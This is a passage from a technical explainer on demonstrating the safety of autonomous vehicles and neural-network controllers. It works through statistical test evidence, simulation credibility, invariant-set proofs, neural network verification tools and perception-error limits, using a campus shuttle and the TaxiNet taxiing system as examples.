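This reaches 95% at about 173,000 hours, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. It is also more useful because it gives the probability that the shuttle meets its requirement, whereas the rule of three only gives the rates at which a clean record would be unlikely.

The saving depends heavily on the prior belief. At 90% confidence the developer needs about 83,000 hours, but at 50% it needs 327,000, more than with no prior. A reviewer should spend more time checking the 80% figure than the formula. That confidence has to come from evidence other than the test hours, such as the quality of the design work or a proof about the steering policy. If a developer is 80% confident because earlier test drives went well, counting those drives in *n* uses the same evidence twice.

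One shuttle would take 86 years to drive even 173,000 hours. The prior reduces the number of hours required, but a small operator still can't log that many.

### Scenarios and simulators

Most hours on the campus loop are uneventful, so the developer learns little from them. Scenario tests concentrate on the difficult moments. Suppose the shuttle meets low sun on a wet road once in every 50 hours of service. It would need 1.5 million hours to meet those conditions 30,000 times, but a large computer could simulate that many encounters in days. If the simulated shuttle stays in its region every time, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the chance of a departure of one in 10,000 encounters, or one in 500,000 hours of service. That is a fifth of the permitted rate, which leaves the rest for other scenarios.

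The saving is real only if low sun on a wet road occurs once in 50 hours and the simulated glare affects the camera as real glare does. The developer must check the once-in-50-hours figure against weather records.

Developers often report coverage as a percentage, but the figure means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. Ten heights of the sun, five levels of wetness, 20 pedestrian positions and ten wind speeds make 10,000 combinations. The shuttle could pass all of them, achieving 100% coverage, and still lose track of the lane marking when the sun is 12 degrees above the horizon, because the nearest heights tested were 10 and 15 degrees. Tracking how often testing turns up something new is more informative, as Favarò and colleagues do for scenarios with a high potential for injury.

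How the scenarios were chosen determines what the results mean. Some programs search for failures by adjusting a scenario until the vehicle crashes. This is a good way to find faults, but 40 crashes in 1,000 runs of such a search don't mean that the vehicle crashes 4% of the time. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. To get a probability, the tester must draw scenarios at random from a model of the surroundings, and the probability applies to that model.

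*TeraSim* (2025) takes the random approach, using simulated traffic that behaves roughly like real drivers. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so camera errors caused none of the crashes. The paper presents the result as validation of its method for estimating crash rates. But checking whether the simulated rate is accurate would require comparing it with Autoware's crash rate on real roads, rather than with the rate for human drivers.

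The UN's January draft rules address this gap. According to Connected Automated Driving, they require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, as well as their track and road tests. Earlier UN guidelines on test methods describe how to do this. The manufacturer documents who built the simulator, which data went into it and what it leaves out. It verifies that the code solves its equations correctly, then validates the output against measurements from real vehicles. It also estimates how much errors in the inputs could change the result.

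For the shuttle, the developer might record 200 real laps, feed the same wind and road slope into the simulator, and compare the offsets. If they agree to within 2 cm, the simulator is credible for ordinary laps, but not necessarily for glare. If a bright streak shifts the real camera's measurement by 80 cm and the simulated camera's by only 15 cm, then 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure are almost no evidence that the shuttle can handle real glare. The developer therefore also has to stage some wet, low-sun runs on a closed track and compare them with the simulator. These must be runs that nobody used to tune the simulator, because otherwise the comparison would only show that the tuning worked.

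### When the record stops applying

On a strict reading, a software update resets *n* to zero. Suppose the university runs ten shuttles and updates them every three months. If the shuttles drive 5,000 hours between them on each version, even a record with no departures can only show that the rate is below about one in 1,700 hours. That limit is 60 times the permitted rate.

Waymo pools the records of all its software versions, on the grounds that smaller groups would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the total could mask a bad version. If one version had driven 5 million miles with five times the usual injury rate, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.72. Waymo does not rely on the pooled record to approve new software. In *Written Testimony* to the U.S. Senate, Peña (2026) says the company conducts a separate internal review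 before every software update, increase in fleet size or extension of territory.

Developers can keep some of their evidence after a system changes if they test its parts separately. Vin and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within a given error, the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading. The developer can therefore prove that the median is accurate in the conditions for which the makers guarantee the accuracy of the radar and laser, and needs to test only the remaining conditions, such as snow. The proof still holds if the camera's network is retrained. This approach gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system at once with the same amount of computing. However, the developer must trust the makers'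 guarantees and show that the whole system is safe if its parts are.

Moving to a new city breaks the condition of representative exposure. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives and 1.95 in Phoenix. None of Waymo's five areas has appreciable snow. Risk also varies with the time of day, and Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, contrasts a Tuesday morning commute with driving past nightlife at 2 a.m. on a weekend. Waymo can't yet adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the public figures for human mileage are yearly averages. The comparison is therefore biased against Waymo's cars if they do more late-night driving than other cars, and in their favor if they do less.

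Rare events are a problem for testing even when nothing changes. Suppose 1,000 different odd situations can arise on the campus loop, each of which makes the shuttle leave its region and occurs once in 10 million hours. Together they cause a departure every 10,000 hours, so the developer would see about ten in 100,000 hours of testing. Fixing all ten would leave 990 and lower the departure rate by only 1%.

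Because injuries are rare, developers may want to count more frequent events instead. The total number of crashes is a poor proxy for injuries because it includes very minor impacts. Infobae reports that Waymo filed 797 crashes with the federal regulator in six months, but in about 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Hard braking is another possible proxy. In a human driver, it may be a sign of inattention, and injury risk may rise with it. A machine can brake hard as a precaution after detecting a child early. If the shuttle's developer sets a target for less hard braking, engineers can meet it by making the shuttle brake later and more gently, which could injure more pedestrians. Before using hard braking as evidence about injuries, the developer would have to show that the two rise and fall together for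 this shuttle, which requires injury data the developer doesn't have.

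## Proving that a policy stays inside a safe region

Showing by driving alone that the shuttle leaves its safe region at most once in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours of driving without a single exit. A proof can support the same claim without any driving, as long as the wind and the camera's errors stay within the limits the proof assumes.

### One step covers them all

In general form, a system model gives the next state as

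*f*(*x*, π(*x*), *w*)

Here *x* is the present state and π the policy, as before, but the disturbance *w* now includes measurement errors as well as gusts. Nobody knows *w* in advance, but the developer assumes that it stays within stated limits. The developer then looks for a set of states *I* with these properties:

- *I* contains every state in which the system may start.
- *I* lies entirely inside the safe region.
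- If the present state is in *I*, the next state is in *I* too, for every disturbance within the limits.

A set *I* is invariant if, whenever the system is in *I* at one step, it is in *I* at the next. If the system starts in an invariant set, then by induction it is in that set at every step. If the set also lies inside the safe region, the system never leaves the safe region.

Most of the work goes into proving the last property, which concerns a single step. Proving it for every state in *I* covers a drive of any length.

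*I* often has to be smaller than the safe region. A car driving toward a wall at 70 km/h from 5 m away is still in the safe region, but it can't stop before hitting the wall. *I* must exclude such states, so for most vehicles *x* has to include speed and direction as well as position.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control invariance from forward invariance. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions would keep the system inside. It is forward invariant if the controller in use keeps the system inside from every state in it. The shuttle's safety case needs to show forward invariance, because even if a careful driver could keep the shuttle inside the set from every position, the network might steer differently.

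### The shuttle's proof

For the proof, suppose the developer has fitted a faster camera and computer, so that the shuttle now senses, decides and acts ten times a second instead of twice. The network's command *u* is now a sideways speed in metres per second, which moves the shuttle by 0.1*u* in one step of 0.1 seconds. With *x* as the offset in metres, the model is

next *x* = *x* + 0.1*u* + *w*

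The sideways push *w* is at most 0.02 m in either direction. The network again uses the measured offset *x* + *e*, where the sensor error *e* is at most *v* in either direction. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

The developer trained the network to steer back towards the centre at a speed of about twice the offset. A verification tool has confirmed that, for every measured offset up to 0.8 m on either side, the command lies within 0.2 m/s of −2 times the measurement. The command is therefore *u* = −2(*x* + *e*) + *d*, where the deviation *d* is at most 0.2. Putting this into the model gives

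next *x* = 0.8*x* − 0.2*e* + 0.1*d* + *w*

In the worst case the last three terms all push outwards, so

|next *x*| ≤ 0.8|*x*| + 0.2*v* + 0.04

Now let *I* be the whole safe region, where |*x*| is at most 0.5. The next offset is at most 0.44 + 0.2*v*, which is no more than 0.5 if *v* is at most 0.3. The measured offset also stays within 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 m, the range for which the tool checked the network. The safe region is therefore invariant as long as the camera is never wrong by more than 0.3 m.

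With a sensor error of 31 cm, a shuttle at the edge could end up at 0.502 m. The 30 cm limit is exact if the developer knows only that the network stays within the 0.2 m/s band.

A more accurate camera allows a stronger result. If *v* is 0.1 m, the bound becomes 0.8|*x*| + 0.06, and a shuttle that starts within 0.3 m of the centre stays within 0.3 m, because 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.3. That leaves a margin of 20 cm. Showing that the real camera stays within either limit requires separate evidence from the road.

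### Weaker results that sound similar

With the better camera, a shuttle that starts 0.5 m off centre is within 0.31 m after 14 steps and stays there. Engineers call this eventual boundedness. It isn't enough for safety on its own, because another shuttle that sways might also settle within 0.31 m but swing out to 0.7 m first, with its side over the footway.

Safety over a finite horizon means that the system stays in the region for a stated number of steps. Suppose gusts can push the shuttle 4 cm in one step instead of 2 cm, and the sensor error can reach 30 cm. The bound is then 0.8|*x*| + 0.12. A shuttle that starts in the centre is within 0.12 m of it after one step, 0.216 m after two and 0.499 m after eight. After nine steps the bound is 0.52 m, which is outside the region, so the proof covers only the first eight steps, or 0.8 seconds. A finite horizon can be enough for a manoeuvre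 that ends, such as an emergency stop, but not for a day's service.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) verifies safety over finite horizons because forward invariance had proved extremely hard to establish beyond the simplest systems. One example is a drone that needs 50 steps to fly past a series of obstacles. In tests, the controllers stayed safe for far longer than the verified number of steps. A safety case should cite the verified steps as proof and the longer runs as test evidence.

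### Bounding a network's output

The shuttle's proof depends on the claim that the network's command stays within 0.2 m/s of −2 times the measurement. A simpler claim, that the command never exceeds 1.8 m/s, would be true but wouldn't support the proof, which needs a bound that relates the network's output to its input. From an offset of 0.5 m, an outward command of 1.8 m/s and a gust would take the shuttle to 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.7 m. The network never gives that command at that offset, but the simpler claim doesn't rule it out.

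A very small network shows how a tool can establish such a bound. It has two hidden neurons. With *y* as the measured offset, the first neuron outputs *y* if that is positive and otherwise zero, and the second outputs −*y* if that is positive and otherwise zero. The command is

*u* = −2.1 × (first neuron) + 1.9 × (second neuron)

The deviation from −2*y* is *u* + 2*y*. A person can see that it is never more than 0.08, because the command is −2.1*y* on one side of the lane and −1.9*y* on the other. Nobody can find such a bound by inspection for a network with 500 neurons, so tools need a mechanical method.

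In interval propagation, the tool gives each quantity a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through the network. If *y* lies between −0.8 and 0.8, each neuron lies between 0 and 0.8, so *u* lies between −1.68 and 1.52. Since 2*y* lies between −1.6 and 1.6, the deviation lies between −3.28 and 3.12. These limits are correct but about 40 times too wide, because the method allows *y* to be 0.8 in one place and −0.8 in another.

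If the input range is cut into 32 pieces, each 5 cm wide, interval propagation shows that the deviation stays within 0.2 on every piece, which proves the claim. In branch and bound, the tool cuts only the pieces on which the check fails, and repeats this until every piece passes or it finds a real violation. Cutting takes little computation with a single input, but 32 pieces along each of six inputs would produce more than a billion pieces.

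Tools can avoid most of that work by using straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers, so that the result still depends on *y*. They can also split on a neuron, which in the example means treating positive and negative *y* separately. Each neuron is then either zero or a straight line, and the deviation is −0.1*y* on one side and 0.1*y* on the other, so two pieces replace the 32.

### Barrier functions

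An interval is enough to describe the shuttle's invariant set, but a vehicle's safe combinations of position, heading and speed can form an awkward shape. Engineers often describe such a set with a barrier function, *h*, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For the shuttle's region, they could use

*h*(*x*) = 0.25 − *x*²

In continuous time, the developer only has to check the edge of the set. By Nagumo's theorem, the set is invariant if the system moves along the edge or inwards at every point on it, given some smoothness conditions.

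A controller that acts in steps can jump across the edge. The earlier policy, which corrected by 2.1 times the offset, steers inwards at 0.5 m and so passes the edge test, but one step later the shuttle is at −0.55 m, beyond the opposite edge. For such a controller, the developer has to check every state inside the set. One common condition is that *h* never falls by more than a fixed fraction of its current value in a step. With a 10 cm sensor error, the shuttle's *h* never falls by more than 5% in a step, so it can't become negative.

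Finding a suitable *h* is usually the hard part. According to Wang, Cohen and colleagues, the best method depends mainly on the number of state variables and on whether the developer has a formula for the system's motion. With few variables and a formula, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability comes closest to the largest possible safe set. It computes how near the system would come to failure from each state under the best possible control. The standard numerical version does this on a grid. For the model car on a race track that Wang, Cohen and colleagues use, which has five state variables, a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10 billion points. With more variables, developers usually have to train a neural network to serve as *h* and then verify that network too.

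Methods like this often show only that safe actions exist. To ensure that the shuttle takes one, the developer can add a safety filter, software that checks each command before it reaches the wheels and replaces unsafe ones. The filter could clip every command to within 0.2 m/s of −2 times the measurement. The proof would then hold for any network, even an untrained one. But the clipped network could do little except follow the simple rule, so a critic might ask why the shuttle needs a network at all. A filter that changes commands only at the edge of the safe set leaves the network more freedom, although the switching can make the ride jerky. Both filters rely on the same camera, so the limit on sensor error still applies.

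### Computing reachable sets

A developer who can't guess an invariant set can compute one by working forwards from a set of starting states. A tool calculates a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats the calculation from that set. With the 10 cm camera, a shuttle that starts within 10 cm of the centre is within 14 cm after one step, 17.2 cm after two and 19.8 cm after three.

The exact sets of reachable states soon become too complicated, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. If no box contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps the boxes cover. If a box does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach that state.

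A verification tool can extend a finite-horizon proof to an invariant set by finding a box of states whose successor fits inside it. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, found such a box for a simple wheeled vehicle that a neural network steered towards a goal. The box for step 23 fitted inside the box for step 22, so the vehicle could never leave the earlier box. That box was about 5.5 units long, and the goal was one unit across. The proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stops there.

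Whether the proof succeeds can depend on the starting set. From 10 cm, the shuttle's sets grow at every step, so none fits inside the one before, even though none exceeds 30 cm. From 40 cm, the next set is 38 cm, which fits inside the first, so the proof takes one step.

Boxes also become too large when the system rotates the set they enclose. A square rotated by 45 degrees needs an upright box with sides 1.41 times as long. If each new box were rotated and enclosed in the same way, after ten rotations the box would be 32 times too wide, although the real set hadn't grown.

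### When the disturbances are random

Wind has no hard limit, so a developer may model it as random with no upper bound. No region of finite width is then invariant, because a strong enough gust will eventually push the system out. The developer can still prove that the system is unlikely to leave the region within a stated time.

The usual tool is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never more than its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most one chance in 1,000 of reaching £1,000. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at £1,000 and expect to leave with more than £1, so the game would be favourable.

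For a vehicle, the developer looks for a function *V* of the state that plays the part of the money. *V* is never negative, is small where the vehicle starts, and is at least some large number *L* everywhere outside the safe region. If *V* is a supermartingale, the probability of ever leaving the region is at most *V*(start)/*L*. With noise that never stops, *V* has to grow a little on average in some states. If its expected growth is at most *c* per step, the probability of leaving within *T* steps is at most

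(*V*(start) + *cT*) / *L*

Suppose the gusts, camera errors and network deviations add up to one random sideways shift per step. The shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 cm, and each is independent of the others. The next offset is then 0.8*x* plus the shift. The developer chooses

*V*(*x*) = *e*^(100*x*²)

which is 1 in the centre of the lane and about 72 billion at the edge of the region. The expected next value works out at about 1.21 × *V*^0.94, which exceeds *V* by at most 0.6. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the probability of a departure in an hour that starts in the centre is at most

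(1 + 0.6 × 36,000) / 72,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000003

That is about one in 3.3 million, well below the permitted one in 100,000. The bound depends heavily on the choice of *V*. The simpler *V*(*x*) = *x*² gives an upper bound of 230, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

The result is also sensitive to the noise. If the standard deviation were 5 cm instead of 4, the best function of the same form would give a limit of only about one in 400. The most doubtful assumption is that the measurement errors are independent from one step to the next. Low sun can push the camera's measurement in the same direction for a minute, or 600 consecutive steps, and the calculation doesn't cover that.

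### What the tools can handle

Tools can now analyse very large networks in isolation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest in which seven tools tried to prove or refute properties of networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,082. The best tools mostly combined the straight-line bounds and branch and bound described above, and ran them on graphics processors.

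The parameter counts are less impressive than they look, because many of the problems only involve checking whether a network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. In some of the problems for the network with 138 million parameters, only one pixel changes. A proof of invariance has to cover every state in the set. One group of problems, cersyve, required tools to check invariance over a whole state space for nine control tasks, but those tasks had two to six state variables and the networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

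Closed loops are harder because errors in the bounds build up from step to step. ARCH-COMP, another annual competition, published 12 such problems in 2025. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran them again in discrete time with their own new tool, CLIPPER, and five others. Four of the 12 specifications appear to be false. For the other eight, the table gives the computing time that CLIPPER and its closest rival, CORA, needed for a proof:

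| Problem | State variables | Neurons | Steps (time covered) | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 100 | 50 (5 s) | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating actuator | 4 | 300 | 20 (20 s) | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | 500 | 50 (10 s) | 79 s | 13 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 (3 s) | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 30 (6 s) | 865 s | 265 s |
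| Same robot, more robust network | 4 | 128 | 30 (6 s) | 106 s | 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 (40 s) | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 192 | 50 (5 s) | No proof | No proof |

No tool solved the last two problems. CLIPPER's developers ran the comparison and had to modify one of the other tools to work in discrete time, though they published the settings they used. CORA was faster on the problems where the vehicle turns, probably because it uses shapes more flexible than boxes.

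None of these proofs covers more than 20 seconds. The car in the first row keeps its distance for five seconds while the vehicle ahead brakes at about 2 m/s², whereas the earlier following-distance example assumed that the vehicle ahead might brake at 8 m/s². A developer can't extend a five-second result to a day's service without finding an invariant set.

Camera input makes verification much harder. Akinwande and colleagues also analyzed an emergency braking system whose network takes images as input, with a second network generating the images in place of a real camera. An earlier team had divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, leaving 2,752, more than a quarter of the 10,000. The shuttle's developer avoids this difficulty by verifying only the steering network and assuming a limit on the camera software's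 error.

The tools can also be wrong. Under the strictest scoring in VNN-COMP, three of the seven gave 62 wrong or unsupported answers between them, although the winner gave none. Most came from a tool whose developer says its positive results are not proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because of differences in rounding. The shuttle's developer could allow for rounding by verifying a band of 0.19 m/s and using 0.2 m/s in the proof. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

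### Checking only at sample points

Training a network to act as a barrier function doesn't guarantee that it will be a valid one. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, trained such a function for a robot that navigates by laser scanner. The robot avoided every collision in environments it had never seen. However, the mathematical guarantee depends on a valid barrier function, and they claim only that the trained one is valid "with high probability". They also leave out sensor noise. A safety case can therefore cite the robot's record as good test evidence, but not as proof.

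The same mistake is possible with the shuttle. Suppose the developer checks the network's command at every centimetre from −0.8 m to 0.8 m and finds it within the band at all 161 points. The network could still have a narrow spike between 41 and 42 cm where it steers outwards at 1 m/s. A shuttle 45 cm off centre whose camera measures 41.5 cm would then move to 55 cm, outside its region.

Checks at sample points can form part of a proof if the developer also bounds how much the policy's output can vary between them. Suppose a tool proves that the output's deviation from −2 times the measurement never changes by more than 12 m/s per metre of offset. No offset is more than half a centimetre from a checked point, so the deviation can differ from the nearest checked value by at most 0.06 m/s. If every checked deviation is within 0.14 m/s, the deviation is within 0.2 m/s across the whole range.

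### Between the steps

An invariant set in discrete time covers only the moments when the model updates the state. In the shuttle's model, *w* is the net push over a tenth of a second, so a gust that pushes the shuttle 6 cm towards the footway and lets it swing back 4 cm within the same step counts as only 2 cm. A shuttle near the edge of the region could leave and return without the model showing it. The developer also has to bound the largest push within a step, or leave a margin for it.

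Longer time steps make the problem worse. The discrete model of the cart in the table takes one-second steps, so a proof about that model doesn't show where the real cart goes between steps. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead defines the reachable set over all times. The controller acts at fixed intervals and holds its command in between, while the tool tracks the motion continuously. This takes more computation, but the proof then also covers the motion between steps.

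### Bounds that are too loose

A tool can also fail to prove a true claim. Chaudhury and colleagues trained a simple policy to steer a vehicle around two obstacles. Every path they simulated missed the obstacles, but the computed boxes overlapped one of them, so they had no proof that the policy was safe. The overlap isn't evidence that the policy is dangerous, but the simulated paths still don't prove it safe. The developer can use a slower, more precise tool or change the policy.

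Changing the policy can work well. Chaudhury and colleagues added a training penalty for large boxes and got a policy that behaved almost identically but had much tighter bounds. The results for the two robot networks in the table suggest the same, since both tools needed far less time for the network that its developers had trained to withstand inputs chosen to be difficult.

For the shuttle, looser bounds on the network's output mean that the proof holds only for smaller camera errors. Suppose the tool could only show that the command stays within 0.4 m/s of −2 times the measurement, although the true deviation never exceeds 0.2 m/s. The bound on the next offset would rise to 0.8|*x*| + 0.2*v* + 0.06, and the safe region could be proved invariant only for sensor errors up to 20 cm instead of 30 cm. The developer could then use more computing time to tighten the bounds on the network, or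 find a camera whose error never exceeds 20 cm.

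## Checking that the model matches the real system

The shuttle's proof holds only while its camera is never wrong by more than 0.3 m. Imagine that a technician knocks the camera while cleaning the roof, and every measurement is now wrong by a steady 0.5 m. The network steers the measured offset towards zero, which takes the true offset towards 0.5 m. Pushes and the network's own deviations can add another 0.2 m. At 0.7 m, the bound on the next offset is

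0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.7

so the shuttle can stay there, with its side 15 cm over the footway. Starting from the centre, it can leave the safe region in 0.6 seconds. The proof contains no mistake, because it covers only cameras that meet the limit.

The proof makes similar assumptions about other parts of the shuttle, and the developer has to check each one against the machine:

| Part of the model | What the proof assumes | How the developer can check it |
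|---|---|---|
| Motion | Each step moves the shuttle sideways by 0.1 times the command | Compare the model with recorded motion |
| Disturbances | No push moves the shuttle more than 2 cm in a step | Measure the movement the model doesn't explain |
| Perception | The camera is never wrong by more than 0.3 m | Compare the camera with a more accurate instrument |
| Timing | A new command, based on a fresh measurement, arrives every 0.1 seconds | Log the delays and stop if an update is late |
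| Code and arithmetic | The shuttle's computer gives the same commands as the verified network | Run both on the same inputs |

### Recorded motion

In conformance testing, engineers record how a machine moves and check that the model allows for every step of the recording. The shuttle's engineers could fit a surveying instrument accurate to a few millimetres, drive round the loop, and calculate for each step

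residual = next offset − present offset − 0.1 × command

The residual is the part of the movement that the command doesn't explain. The model fits the recording if no residual exceeds 2 cm in either direction. An hour of driving gives 36,000 residuals, and all of them must be within this limit because a single larger one violates the assumption. For a simulator, a small average residual might be enough.

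Suppose the steering motor is slow and completes only 80% of the commanded movement within a step. At a command of 1 m/s, the shuttle moves 8 cm instead of 10 cm. The delay alone uses up the 2 cm allowance, and any gust in the wrong direction pushes the total over it. The developer can fit a faster motor, put the delay into the model, or raise the allowance and repeat the proof. With an allowance of 3 cm, the safe region is still invariant, but only for camera errors up to 25 cm instead of 30 cm.

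The recordings should include the hardest conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), such as a full load of passengers on worn tyres. Even then, the largest push recorded in April is weak evidence of how hard a November gale could push the vehicle. The developer can partly address this by fitting a wind gauge and suspending the service whenever the wind is stronger than in the tests.

Real hardware can also fail requirements that the system appeared to meet in simulation. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris. Researchers checked it against 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place. Tests on a physical rig exposed hardware limitations where the simulation had suggested that the arm met the requirements.

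### Late measurements

A late measurement acts like extra camera error, because the shuttle has moved in the meantime. Inside the safe region, when the camera error is at most 10 cm, the network commands at most 1.4 m/s. The shuttle can therefore move up to 14 cm in a step, and a push can add 2 cm. A measurement that is one step old can be wrong by 10 + 16 = 26 cm, which is within the 30 cm limit. If it is two steps old, the error can reach 42 cm and the proof no longer applies.

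The shuttle can tolerate one missed update but not two in a row. A timer can enforce this limit by starting a controlled stop when the second update fails to arrive. Average delay is a poor guide because a computer that usually responds in 0.05 seconds may occasionally take 0.3 seconds while it writes a log file.

### TaxiNet

Perception is the hardest part to check, because nobody can write a formal specification of what a lane marking looks like in every kind of light. Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a handwritten rule turns those estimates into a steering angle.

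*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 4,000 runs of TaxiNet in a flight simulator, with varying times of day, weather and starting positions. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

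Boeing hadn't told the academic researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to infer the causes of the failures from the test results. The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where another runway crossed its own. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, when its shadow moved across the picture. The researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour stopped. When they gave the steering rule the true position instead of the network's estimate, every run that had failed now succeeded, so the fault was in perception. One retrained version left the runway in only 0.6% of runs but still had trouble at the intersection.

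These runs found failures but couldn't prove their absence. Katz, Corso and colleagues sought a proof in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained a second network to produce a runway image for any offset and heading, then joined it to a steering network for the same task. The combined network takes four numbers instead of an image: the offset, the heading, and two that stand for other variation between images. Existing tools could then prove that an aircraft starting on the runway with a small enough heading error stays on it and reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds.

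The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on a 200 m stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for later work, so the proof doesn't cover the shadows and crossing runways that had caused trouble for Boeing's network. To see how much the generator missed, they measured the distance between each training image and the closest generated one. This is a sensible way to compare generators, but the steering network can still give different estimates for two images that are close pixel by pixel.

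The proof also depended on simplifying the problem. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the original colour images of 200 × 360 pixels were reduced to grey ones of 8 × 16. The analysis also assumed that the controller acts exactly once a second, in which time the aircraft rolls 5 m. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) removed that assumption in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*.

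### Perception error as an assumption

Engineers can avoid modelling images by including only a limit on the error in the proof, as the shuttle's developer does. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to find such limits for TaxiNet. The method first allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, then works out which conditions they must meet for the rest of the system to be safe. Engineers then have to show that the real network meets those conditions.

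In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured a taxiing network's errors on simulated images. They then calculated whether the worst sequence of errors up to a given size could take the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. Starting from the centreline, the aircraft was safe with error limits that covered 99.68% of the measured errors. It was unsafe with limits that covered 99.7%, although some other settings of the steering rule still kept it safe.

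The result does not cover about three in every 1,000 images, whose errors were larger than the proof allows. It also proves nothing about real images. However, the worst-case calculation finds dangers that random trials miss. In a second example, with a simulated rover, 10,000 random trials from each starting state missed many states from which bad enough errors lead to a collision.

Conformal prediction is a statistical way to set the limit. If the developer measures 999 camera errors under the same conditions as the next one, the next error has at most a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding the largest of them. Turnquist (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calculates separate limits for different parts of the state space, because the size of the error depends on what the vehicle is doing. In two case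 studies this gave less cautious results than existing methods. For the shuttle, separate limits would keep large errors near the centre, where they do less harm, from loosening the limit near the footway.

If one image in 1,000 is bad, a camera that takes ten images a second produces a bad one every 100 seconds. The shuttle is allowed to leave its safe region only once in 100,000 hours, or 3.6 billion images. But an isolated bad image does little harm. If the shuttle is 0.3 m off centre and a single measurement is wrong by a metre, the next offset is at most 0.48 m. An error that lasts is much more dangerous, and low sun on a wet road can affect hundreds of images in a row. The developer should therefore record how long large errors last as well as how often they occur.

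### Modelling the camera in 2025 and 2026

A limit on the error is no more reliable than the measurements behind it, so some researchers still want to prove properties of the images themselves. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how much each pixel can change when objects in the scene move or turn, then uses those limits to bound the vehicle's future states.

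*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also replaces the camera with a generator. The generator's extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of conditions. The two extra inputs to the TaxiNet generator had no clear physical meaning.

They tested their verification method on an emergency braking problem that Cai and colleagues had left 38% undecided. Using the same generator of grey images as before, the method decided all 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failing run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. For colour images, they used their own generator and proved 4,677 combinations safe, found 3,498 failing and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which the method hadn't yet reached.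 They had to replace the benchmark's image-reading network with a type easier to verify.

This is fast progress on a problem that looked out of reach in 2021. However, Akinwande and colleagues trained and checked their generator on simulated images, and they say no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. The developer of a real car would still have to compare the generator's output with photographs from the road.

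### Mixing proofs with tests

Vin and colleagues measured how much they gained by testing only the conditions that their proofs didn't cover. For their emergency braking system, the proof about the three distance sensors covered 35% of the cases, so they spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could show that the system met its requirement with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

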